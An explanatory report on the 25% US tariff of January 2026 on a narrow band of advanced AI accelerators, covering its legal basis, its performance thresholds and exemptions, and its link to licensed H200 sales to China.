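# The January 2026 US tariff on advanced AI chips bound for China

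## What is the January 2026 chip tariff, and where did it come from?

President Donald Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on 14 January 2026. It puts a 25% tariff on US imports of a small class of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and of some products that contain them. The tariff took effect at 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on 15 January. The order, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), keeps the tariff in force until the government expressly reduces, changes or ends it. An annex sets the technical limits for the chips it covers. A fact sheet released with the order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, lists as examples the H200, from the American company Nvidia, and the MI325X, from its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD).

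Most American users of these chips owe nothing, because the proclamation exempts chips imported for US data centres, research and development, startups and a list of other domestic uses. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that enter the country only to be re-exported, including those bound for China. A licensing rule from the same week requires chips bound for China to be tested in the United States before they go to the buyer, so they incur the tariff when they enter. But neither the body of the proclamation nor the fact sheet mentions China. The stated purpose in both is to make the United States less dependent on foreign chip factories.

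The January 2026 tariff combined two largely unrelated efforts that the US government pursued through much of 2025. One was to get a share of what American companies earned from selling AI chips to China. The other was an investigation into whether US reliance on imported chips endangered national security.

### Accelerators, licences and tariffs

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model both consist largely of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, which an ordinary processor does slowly. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first developed to draw images on screens. Data-centre operators wire thousands of them together, so a chip must exchange data quickly with its memory and with neighbouring chips as well as calculate quickly. US export rules limit all of these speeds. In its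 quarterly report of May 2026, Nvidia lists processing performance, performance density (roughly, performance for the chip's size), interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth among the quantities that determine whether it may ship a chip to China.

Nvidia and AMD design their accelerators in the United States but own no factories that could make them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a contract manufacturer, makes the H200 and the MI325X in Taiwan. Nvidia told shareholders in the same report that its business depends on overseas suppliers, especially in Taiwan and South Korea. An accelerator it sells to a Chinese company could therefore travel from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese data centre without entering the United States.

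The US government can still stop that sale, because its export controls extend to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A company needs an export licence to send a controlled product to a given buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses the licence and may attach conditions. BIS ordinarily uses licensing to control who may have the chip, not to raise money.

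A tariff is a tax on goods coming into the country. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) collects it from the importer at "entry for consumption", the customs step that releases goods into the American market. The rate in the proclamation is *ad valorem*, a percentage of the goods' value. At 25%, the importer would owe $5,000 on a chip entered at $20,000. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to China needs an export licence but is not subject to a US tariff. A tariff was therefore not the obvious way to charge for sales to China, which is why the government did not begin with one.

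### From export controls to a share of the sales

The United States began restricting sales of AI accelerators to China in 2022. The first limits came in August, when the government required licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, according to the company. In October, the Commerce Department under President Joe Biden issued general rules. These aimed to keep powerful processors away from China's military and surveillance agencies, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chipmakers responded by building weaker versions that fell below the limits, and in October 2023 the department widened the rules to cover those too. Nvidia's A800 and H800 became restricted that month, as did its RTX 4090, a card for gaming computers.

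Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, was even weaker, and the US government tolerated it for a time. Becher quotes Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, as saying that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" of that grade to China, while the best ones stayed with the United States and its allies.

The Trump administration ended that tolerance on 9 April 2025, when it told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would need a licence, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in its quarterly results. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that the restriction also applied to AMD's comparable chip, the MI308, and that there was concern the H20's fast connections could make it useful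 in supercomputers.

This was expensive for Nvidia. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments that no longer had a market, less than the $5.5 billion it had first warned of, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. A levy can look cheap by comparison, because a company that recovers $8 billion of sales and hands over 15% of them still has $6.8 billion in revenue.

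In July the administration reversed course and told both companies that sales could resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement with China over rare earth magnets, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), an Associated Press report. Becher puts more weight on intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The two explanations are compatible, and neither has much to do with the concern about supercomputers three months earlier.

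At a White House press conference on 11 August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China. He had wanted 20% and credited Huang with bargaining the figure down. Ruwitch (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*, quotes Trump's account of the conversation, in which he asked Nvidia to pay the country something "because I'm giving you a release". By that account, the money was the price of the licence. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, immediately objected that this made it an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. But Fortune (2025) reported later that month that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the deal as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell to China.

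The government never published a regulation for the arrangement, so no published rule fixed which revenue counted, when the money was due or what would happen to a company that did not pay. On 27 August Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of H20 revenue but had issued no rule that required it (Nvidia, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). She also said that some Chinese customers had received licences but that Nvidia had not yet shipped them anything. In a filing quoted at length in Capital Brief's *Nvidia warns Trump's demand for 15% H20 revenue cut risks litigation*, Nvidia warned that any government request for a percentage of its revenue "may subject us to litigation", raise its costs and benefit competitors that had made no such deal. It is unusual for a company to tell its shareholders that a deal with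 the president could get it sued.

There was little revenue to share. Kress had thought $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s might ship in the following quarter if political obstacles cleared, which would have meant $300 million to $750 million for the government at 15%. But Beijing was urging Chinese firms not to use the chip. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026, puts H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million, 15% of which is $9 million. In May 2026 Nvidia still described the government's share as an expectation, now of "15% or more", and there was still no regulation for it.

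### The December announcement

By the end of 2025 Trump had moved on to a better chip and a higher percentage. *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025) reproduces the full text of his 8 December announcement on Truth Social, the president's social network. Trump wrote that he had told President Xi Jinping that the United States would let Nvidia ship its H200 to "approved customers in China, and other Countries", under conditions that protected national security. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin generation. The Commerce Department was finalising the details, and the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies.

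Trump's December post covered payment in one sentence, "$25% will be paid to the United States of America" (the dollar sign is in the original). Trump did not specify who would pay, what the 25% was a percentage of, or how the government would collect it. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump says US will allow sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025) remarked on the lack of detail about payment. In August the base had been revenue, but the December sentence could describe either a fee on revenue or a duty on the value of the goods. The same article described the announcement as an agreement with Xi, whereas Trump wrote only that he had informed Xi and that Xi "responded positively".

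Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, to fit under American export limits, whereas the H200 was a full-strength accelerator that it was selling to data centres elsewhere. The Biden administration's last major chip rule, in January 2025, would have imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the H200, but the Trump administration said that May that it would rescind the rule. Trump's post mocked the earlier policy of making companies build "degraded" products for the Chinese market.

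Nvidia also had better chips than the H200, as Boak (2025) pointed out in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*. Kress had told analysts in August that one cloud company was already seeing ten times the performance of the H100, a close relative of the H200, when it ran reasoning models on Nvidia's latest Blackwell systems. That is a vendor's figure for one kind of work, but it helps explain how the administration could call the H200 safe to sell. Nvidia applauded the decision, singling out the Commerce Department's vetting of buyers as a "thoughtful balance" between economic and security interests. Boak does not report Nvidia saying anything about the 25%.

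### The investigation of chip imports

The legal authority for collecting the money came from Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president act against imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department first investigates whether the quantity or circumstances of a product's import pose such a threat. According to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), the department has 270 days to report to the president, who then has 90 days to decide what action is needed to "adjust the imports". The president can impose a tariff, negotiate with foreign governments or do both. If negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days, the president can take other measures. By January 2026 Trump had used Section 232 on steel, aluminium, copper, cars and lumber.

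Lutnick opened the investigation of semiconductors on 1 April 2025, eight days before the government told Nvidia about the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Section 232 National Security Investigation* (2025) covered bare wafers, older "legacy" chips, the most advanced chips, the machines that make chips, and any product containing a chip, which includes most of the electronics trade.

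The public had until 7 May to comment on the thirteen subjects listed in the April 2025 notice, and on anything else relevant. BIS asked how much of American demand domestic factories could meet, by product type and "node size" (the generation of the manufacturing process). It also asked how much of the imported supply came from a few foreign plants, how foreign subsidies affected American producers, whether foreign governments might use their control of supply as a weapon, and whether tariffs or quotas were necessary. None of the listed subjects concerned American chip sales to China or singled out AI accelerators such as the H20.

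The Commerce Department delivered its report to Trump on 22 December 2025, five days before the deadline and two weeks after the H200 announcement. The statute requires the government to publish a version of such a report in the *Federal Register*. Cassidy Levy Kent noted on 15 January 2026 that the government had not yet done so, and no public version appears to have been published since. Outsiders therefore know the findings only from the summary in the proclamation, which does not include the evidence behind them.

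According to that summary, the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but "fully manufactures" only about 10% of the chips it requires. The proclamation does not define "fully", but the word presumably excludes chips made partly in the United States and partly abroad. If so, the country's share of any single stage of production could be higher. Lutnick found that domestic capacity was too low for projected defence needs and commercial demand, and that chips were essential to radar, missile guidance, electronic warfare and all sixteen sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure. The examples include telephone networks, nuclear reactors and pacemakers. On this reasoning, an interruption of foreign supply could strain both industry and the armed forces.

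These findings are about dependence, and they would apply to almost any imported chip. The tariff is based on a further, narrower finding. Lutnick found that AI chips are an important element of many data centres, and that importing them in current quantities and circumstances threatens national security when the imports do not contribute to building out the American technology supply chain. Under this finding, whether an imported accelerator is a threat depends on what happens to it after it arrives. One that is only tested in the United States before going on to Shanghai does not help the build-out, unlike one installed in a data centre in Texas.

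Lutnick recommended acting in two phases. In the first, the government would continue trade negotiations that might strengthen the American chip industry and immediately place a 25% tariff on "a very narrow category of semiconductors", exempting chips that support the domestic build-out. In the second, after the negotiations ended, it would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production. The first-phase tariff does little directly about the diagnosed problem, that the country makes only a tenth of its own chips, because it covers only a few accelerator models and spares most domestic users. The measures with a real chance of shifting production are all in the second phase.

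### 14 January 2026

Trump had until late March to respond to the report but did so in 23 days. In the proclamation, he accepted the finding of a threat, ordered Lutnick and the US Trade Representative to pursue negotiations, and imposed the narrow tariff. He did not formally adopt the whole two-phase plan, writing only that he "may consider" significant tariffs on semiconductors in general, depending on how the talks went. Cassidy Levy Kent observed that the immediate measures nonetheless correspond closely to the first phase.

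They correspond just as closely to the December post. The rate is the same 25%. The fact sheet's first example of a covered chip is the H200, which Trump had offered to Chinese buyers five weeks earlier. The second is from AMD, and Trump had promised in the post to take the same approach to that company. BIS had just revised its licensing policy for exports to China of the H200 and its equivalents, and one new condition was independent testing in the United States, which would bring the chips through American customs. Cassidy Levy Kent pointed out the overlap the day after the signing, but noted that the proclamation does not link the tariff to the December announcement. If the tariff was meant to carry out that announcement, the firm wrote, that would be "a novel use of Section 232 authority".

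According to Nvidia's later filings, the government granted it a first licence in February 2026 to ship small amounts of the H200 to specific Chinese customers, on condition that the chips be inspected in the United States before delivery. As a result, Nvidia told its shareholders, any H200 it ships under the programme will owe the 25% tariff on entering the country. It also warned that it might be unable to pass some or all of that cost on to its customers, and repeated the warning about litigation that it had first given over the H20.

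## Which chips does the tariff cover, and which are exempt?

The proclamation names no chips, though the White House's fact sheet gave two examples. Under the proclamation's annex, the 25% tariff applies only if the product's tariff number is listed, the speeds of the chip and its memory are within set limits, and the product's use is not exempt. Importers have to check these conditions in that order.

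### The tariff numbers

The White House limited the tariff to three product categories in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, the official list of US import duties. The categories, numbered 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, all concern "automatic data processing machines", the schedule's term for computers.

Number 8471.50 is for processing units, with or without one or two storage, input or output units in the same housing, unless they belong under 8471.41 or 8471.49. Data-centre servers generally fall under this number. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling of 31 March, places the GB300 NVL72 there, a rack of 18 trays with four Nvidia GPUs each. Number 8471.80 is for "other units" of computers, according to the World Customs Organization's *Harmonized System*, the international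 classification that the US schedule follows. Number 8473.30 is for computer parts and accessories. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* gives 8471.50 the wording for parts and accessories, which would wrongly suggest that whole servers are not covered.

An accelerator usually ships as a circuit board that carries the chip and its memory, and a recent court case indicates how such a board should be classified. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, Wang (2026), a judge of the US Court of International Trade, classified an Nvidia board for mining cryptocurrency under 8473.30. The board had a GPU and eight gigabytes of memory, and it worked only when connected to a computer with a central processor. The government had argued for a number in heading 8543, which is not on the tariff's list. The ruling came on 27 January 2026, less than two weeks after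 the tariff took effect. If the government's argument had succeeded and been extended to AI accelerators, it could have moved some of them outside the tariff.

Customs law treats a bare chip as a different product. The notes to the tariff schedule, in USITC's *Nuclear Reactors, Boilers, Machinery and Mechanical Appliances; Parts Thereof*, place integrated circuits in heading 8542, which is not on the list of covered headings. Gastelum (2026), in *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero*, an article for the customs broker Joffroy Global, writes that the so-called semiconductor tariff "does not sit on the semiconductor line at all". This probably matters little for the H200, because Nvidia sells it as a module or a card. But the annex refers to products that either are logic chips or contain one, and the omission of heading 8542 leaves the first part of that wording with little effect.

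The 25% tariff applies to the full value of a product that contains a covered chip, and the annex has no rule for charging only on the chip. The tariff on an imported $300,000 server containing H200s would be $75,000, even though some of that value is in its other processors, power supply and casing. The ordinary duty on goods under 8471.50 is zero, so most servers would owe no duty without the new tariff.

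### Calculating a chip's performance

The performance limits form two separate bands. A chip is within them if it has either:

- total processing performance (TPP) above 14,000 and below 17,500, with DRAM bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s); or
- TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with DRAM bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s.

TPP is a measure of computing power that the government borrowed from its export controls. The formula is:

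TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Datasheet figures normally include this doubling, so an importer can multiply the listed trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied.

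Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length offsets this. In the annex's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits give a TPP of 4,800, as do 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the importer has to use the highest.

Nvidia's headline speeds for its recent accelerators include the gain from sparsity, a feature that lets the chips skip some multiplications by zero. The annex counts only "dense" calculation, which excludes that gain. Nvidia's *H200 GPU Datasheet* (2024) lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the SXM version, the module that goes into large AI servers. The dense speed is half that, 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is inside the lower band. An importer who forgot to halve the figure would get 31,664, far above both bands, and would wrongly conclude that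 the tariff did not cover the H200.

DRAM bandwidth is the combined speed of all links between the chip and its working memory, whether that memory shares a package with the chip or sits separately on the board. Memory that the chip reaches over an interconnect does not count. The H200's DRAM bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, or 4,800 GB/s.

The table compares the main accelerators with both limits. The figures for the H200 and H100 versions come from Nvidia's datasheets, and those for the other chips are commonly published specifications, some rounded.

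| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, lower band |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes, upper band |
| Nvidia GH200, 144 GB | 15,832 | 4,900 | Probably, lower band |
| Nvidia GH200, 96 GB | 15,832 | 4,000 | No: bandwidth too low |
| Nvidia H200 NVL | 13,364 | 4,800 | No: TPP too low |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 15,832 | 3,350 | No: bandwidth too low |
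| Nvidia H100 NVL | 13,364 | 3,900 | No: both too low |
| Nvidia H100 PCIe | 12,104 | 2,000 | No: both too low |
| AMD MI300X | 20,919 | 5,300 | No: bandwidth too low for the upper band, TPP too high for the lower |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No: both too low |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No: both too high |

The bands closely fit the two chips named in the fact sheet. The limits were "designed to capture" chips such as the H200 and MI325X, according to an analysis that ECIA, a trade association for electronic components companies, shared with its members. The H100 SXM computes as fast as the H200 SXM and falls outside the bands only because its memory is slower. The same is true of AMD's MI300X compared with the MI325X.

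The H200 NVL is an air-cooled card version of the H200, with the same memory speed but less computing power. On Nvidia's published figures it owes no tariff, because its TPP is about 640 below the floor of the lower band. The fact sheet refers to the H200 without distinguishing versions, and Nvidia has told shareholders that any H200 it ships under the China licensing programme will owe the 25%. The annex does not support a claim that broad, unless Nvidia meant only the SXM version. It would be hard to argue that the NVL's true performance is higher, since the annex takes a chip's speed from the manufacturer's published claims.

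The GH200 is a harder case. It joins an H100-type GPU to a central processor that has its own memory. In the larger version, the GPU's memory bandwidth is about 4,900 GB/s, just inside the lower band. Adding the central processor's memory, at roughly 500 GB/s, would put the total over the 5,000 GB/s ceiling. But the GPU reaches that memory through a link to the central processor, so the memory probably counts as remote and is excluded from the calculation. In that case, the tariff covers the larger GH200. An importer with a lot of money at stake would want a customs ruling.

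### Why faster chips owe nothing

The tariff has ceilings as well as floors, unlike most technology controls, which cover everything above a threshold. It therefore doesn't cover Nvidia's B200, which has more than twice the H200's computing power, or chips that fall in the gap between the bands. An importer of B200s owes nothing under the proclamation, whether the chips are going to a US data centre, a warehouse or a buyer in another country.

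The national security finding does not easily explain these ceilings. If imported AI chips are a threat when they do not help build out the American supply chain, the most powerful ones should be at least as concerning as the H200. The ceilings make more sense if the tariff is a way to charge for the sales to China that Trump approved in December. He had excluded the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, from that offer, so there were no approved sales of those chips to China to take a share of.

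Even on that reading, the tariff and the licensing rule issued the same week don't cover exactly the same chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It set no minimums, and BIS stated that the rule covers "less advanced chips" as well as the H200 and its equivalents. An H100, an H200 NVL or an MI300X could therefore qualify for a licence to China under the rule's performance limits and still not be subject to the tariff when imported into the United States for testing. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) incorrectly describes the tariff as applying to chips with "the same performance thresholds".

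Because the bands are narrow, manufacturers could also avoid the tariff by slightly redesigning their chips. The MI325X has a TPP only 119 above the floor of its band, so a version that AMD advertised as 0.6% slower would fall outside it. Cutting the H200 SXM's memory speed by about 6% would have the same effect. The licensing rule makes this difficult for chips going to China, because the model must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the applicant has to explain any change to the model's specifications since launch. A manufacturer selling elsewhere would not have to meet these requirements, though it would also have much less reason to bring the chips through the United States.

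### The seven exempt uses

A chip within the limits can still enter free of the tariff if the importer will use it in the United States for one of seven purposes. Each purpose has its own code, which the importer files with customs instead of 9903.79.01, the code for goods subject to the 25% tariff.

| Code | Exempt use | Definition or examples in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.03 | US data centres | A facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation |
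| 9903.79.04 | Repairs or replacements in the United States | None |
| 9903.79.05 | Research and development in the United States | Systematic study, or the systematic application of knowledge to make useful products, services or methods |
| 9903.79.06 | Use by startups in the United States | An "emerging growth company" under US securities law |
| 9903.79.07 | Consumer electronics outside data centres | Gaming, personal computing, professional visualisation, workstations, automotive uses |
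| 9903.79.08 | Civil industrial uses outside data centres | Factory robotics, industrial machinery |
| 9903.79.09 | US public sector uses | None |

Another code, 9903.79.02, also has a zero rate and covers goods that have one of the three tariff numbers but whose chips are outside the performance bands. A B200 board enters under this code regardless of how it will be used. An H200 SXM enters under 9903.79.03 because it is going to a data centre, and the same board could face a 25% tariff if it were bound for a different customer. Withdrawing the data-centre exemption would end the zero rate for the H200 without affecting the B200.

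The data-centre exemption matters most commercially, but it is narrower than its name suggests. Many ordinary data centres are much smaller than its 100-megawatt threshold. An H200 SXM draws up to 700 watts, so 100 megawatts would run more than 140,000 of them if none of the power went to cooling or other equipment. The annex also requires the load to be "new" but does not define a starting date, so it is unclear whether an operator that replaces old servers in an existing building would qualify.

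Smaller operators may qualify under another exemption, for research and development. The definition includes the design and improvement of prototypes and processes, which would cover much of the work of developing an AI model. It would be harder to apply to a routine check that a chip matches its datasheet, such as the testing that BIS requires before export to China.

The startup exemption can cover firms with hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. It uses the category of "emerging growth company", which Congress created to ease the rules for firms going public and which has a revenue ceiling of $1 billion a year that rises with inflation. The companies most likely to miss out on every exemption are large, established ones that run finished AI models in data centres below 100 megawatts. They are too big to be startups, their work is not research, and the consumer and industrial exemptions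 exclude data centres.

Those consumer and industrial exemptions probably have little effect at present. Gaming cards and factory robots rarely contain anything as fast as an H200, so their importers would normally file under 9903.79.02 without having to show how the product will be used. The exemptions would matter more if the government widened the performance bands.

The repair exemption is unusual because, on Morgan Lewis's reading, it implies that a chip brought in for repair could go back to its owner abroad. On that reading, a foreign data centre could send a faulty H200 to the United States to be fixed without the importer owing the 25% tariff. The public-sector exemption is not defined, so it is unclear whether it covers groups beyond government agencies, such as public universities or contractors.

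Under the proclamation, the Commerce Secretary can exempt other uses after determining that they would strengthen the American technology supply chain or domestic capacity to manufacture "derivatives" of semiconductors, meaning products made with chips. The Secretary may consider any factors that seem relevant, and an operator of small data centres would have a reasonable case for an exemption. Gastelum reported in August 2026 that the rate and all nine codes had not changed since they were issued, which suggests that no additional use had received its own code by then.

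### What importers have to prove

The government has given much less detail about the evidence needed to claim an exempt use than about which chips are covered. *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (CSMS 67400472, 14 January 2026), a message from U.S. Customs and Border Protection to importers, lists the code to file in each case but does not specify any certificate, contract or other document to support a claim of exempt use. The proclamation left the Commerce Secretary to decide whether "end-use certifications" were necessary, and required the Secretary to publish any changes in the *Federal Register*.

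The day after the signing, the accountancy firm EY advised importers to watch for further guidance in *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). No rule on proof appears to have followed. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Harmonized System Update (HSU) 2601 and 2602* (2026) records that the agency had loaded the new codes into its filing system, and refers importers back to the January message for guidance on using them.

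Importers would be unwise to treat this silence as permission to claim anything. White & Case points out that for other US duties that depend on use, such as those on some farm machinery, CBP requires importers to keep and submit documents showing how the goods were actually used. The law firm Snell & Wilmer similarly advises importers, in *The Continued Utilization of Tariffs to Control the Semiconductor Industry*, to document their claims well because CBP may audit even those who have followed the rules.

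Customs brokers have filled part of the gap. Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026) is a form for clients whose goods fall under one of the three tariff numbers. The client describes the goods and signs to acknowledge its responsibilities as importer. The form carries a warning that unpaid duty can lead to "adverse action from CBP". Gastelum recommends a statement for each claim, dated before the goods enter and signed by the person who decides how they will be used. The manufacturer's specification sheet should be enough to support a claim that the chip is outside the bands.

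Gastelum also points out that the person who files the customs entry seldom knows the end use. A cloud company that imports servers for its own building can easily say where they are going, but a distributor that imports H200s for stock may not have a buyer yet. The annex does not specify how long a chip must remain in its exempt use, so it is unclear what happens if a data centre imports H200s free of the tariff and sells them abroad a year later.

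### Chips re-exported to countries other than China

The tariff does not depend on which country a chip is later exported to. A covered chip that enters the United States for consumption and then goes to Germany or Saudi Arabia is subject to the same 25% duty as one that goes to China, because neither has an exempt use in the United States. The importer cannot reclaim the duty on export, because the proclamation rules out drawback, the refund normally available. The legal text therefore covers more than chips later exported to China, although White & Case states at one point that the tariff applies only to those. That statement fairly describes the tariff's apparent purpose.

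CBP also applies the tariff to covered goods regardless of their country of origin, and a trade agreement does not remove it. The GB300 rack in the March ruling came from an assembly plant in Mexico and qualified for preferential treatment under the North American trade agreement. A rack of H200s from the same plant could qualify too, but its importer would still owe the 25% tariff unless the rack had an exempt use.

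Sellers to most countries can avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Asia. But an American manufacturer that imports H200 boards, builds them into servers in Texas and sells the servers to a German company would owe 25% on the boards, because no listed exemption fits. A competitor that assembled the same servers in Taiwan and shipped them directly to Germany would owe nothing. This penalises the kind of domestic manufacturing that the proclamation is meant to encourage. The Secretary has the power to add exemptions, and this case is an obvious candidate.

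## How does a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer come to pay a US import tariff?

H200s made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer incur the US tariff because they are shipped through the United States. The buyer has no commercial reason to want this detour, but the US government will, in practice, license the sale only if the chips leave for China from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security set that condition in the licensing rule it filed on 13 January 2026, the day before Trump signed the tariff proclamation. The rule and the proclamation took effect on 15 January.

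### Why the chips cannot go directly

Until January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. It then switched to case-by-case review for the H200, the MI325X and less powerful chips, but only for exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from one foreign country to another, which US law calls "reexports". Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* describes this in stronger terms, as a policy of denial.

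BIS could still license a direct shipment from Taiwan, because a presumption of denial is not a complete ban. The exporter would have to explain why it deserved an exception when an approved route existed, and BIS would presumably notice that a direct shipment would also avoid the 25% tariff.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries, so a Chinese cloud company has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its data centre in Singapore.

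Chinese companies can also rent computing power from a foreign data centre, whose owner can have chips shipped straight from Taiwan without paying the tariff. BIS restricted this in a further rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies based in China with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is about 758 H200 SXMs. The rule also added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists affects the January policy on direct sales to China.

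### What the exporter has to certify

To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that the sale meets many conditions, several of which protect American customers. The exporter may not send China and Macau more than 50% of the amount of the same model it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counted from the model's launch to the date of the application. A company that had shipped a million H200s to American users could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The regulation measures the limit in TPP rather than units, which makes no difference for a single model. The limit stops rising once American customers switch to newer chips, and it would be zero for a chip sold only in China.

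The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. The sales also must not divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This last condition is hard to prove because, when a contract manufacturer's best production lines are full, almost any wafer it processes for China displaces something else. BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" the certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but it gave no test for diversion.

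Other conditions concern the buyer. Military, intelligence and weapons users may not receive the chips or access them remotely. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, BIS wants a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer needs BIS's agreement to share the weights of an AI model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) with anyone not named in the licence. An American exporter must vouch for all this but can do little to check what happens in a Chinese data centre after delivery.

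The condition most relevant to the tariff is that an independent laboratory must test the chips before export to confirm that their computing power, memory speed, memory capacity and interconnect speed are no higher than the exporter stated. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee, and no company from China or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. It can test a sample it picks from each batch. BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the laboratory's clients then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

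The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why the laboratory should be independent, but not why it should test the chips in the United States. An American laboratory could take the same measurements in Taipei. Testing in the United States is reasonable because officials can supervise a domestic laboratory more easily, and a seller would find it harder to swap the chips between the test and the flight to China. Still, the test seems unlikely to reveal much, because Nvidia had published the H200's specifications long before the rule. In its press release, BIS described the test as a check of "performance and security", but the rule doesn't assign the laboratory any security checks.

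The licensing rule does not mention the tariff. As late as April, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) said only that the chips would "presumably" owe the 25% tariff when they entered the US for testing.

### One shipment, step by step

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 1,000 H200 SXM modules at an assumed price of $20,000 each. A cautious exporter would proceed as follows:

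1. It applies to BIS for an export licence, with the certifications and a commitment to supply the laboratory's certificate before export.
2. BIS grants the licence.
3. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, and contractors combine them with memory and mount them on boards.
4. The boards arrive in the United States. The importer enters them for consumption under tariff number 8473.30 and code 9903.79.01.
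5. CBP releases the boards. The importer deposits the duty, normally within ten working days. At a customs value of $20,000 per module, it owes $5 million.
6. The laboratory picks its sample, tests it and issues the certificate.
7. The exporter sends the certificate to BIS and ships all 1,000 modules to China.

The fourth step is called "entry for consumption" even though nobody in the United States is going to use the chips. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) explains that the duty attaches on entry, so exporting the chips afterwards does not cancel it.

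The rule also allows the import and the test to come before the licence, which is the order White & Case describes. But an importer that brought in the chips first would risk owing $5 million on goods it then could not sell to China. Nvidia's February 2026 licence, which requires inspection before delivery, fits the licence-first order above.

Neither BIS nor CBP has specified who must act as the importer of record, the party legally responsible for the customs declaration and the duty. BIS placed its obligations on the exporter, and CBP addressed its message to "importers, brokers, and filers" in general. Under ordinary customs law, the owner or purchaser of the goods can be the importer of record, or can appoint a licensed broker. The importer of record could therefore be Nvidia, a server manufacturer, a distributor or even the Chinese buyer acting through an American agent. Nvidia warned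 shareholders that it might be unable to pass on the cost, which suggests that it expects to bear at least some of it.

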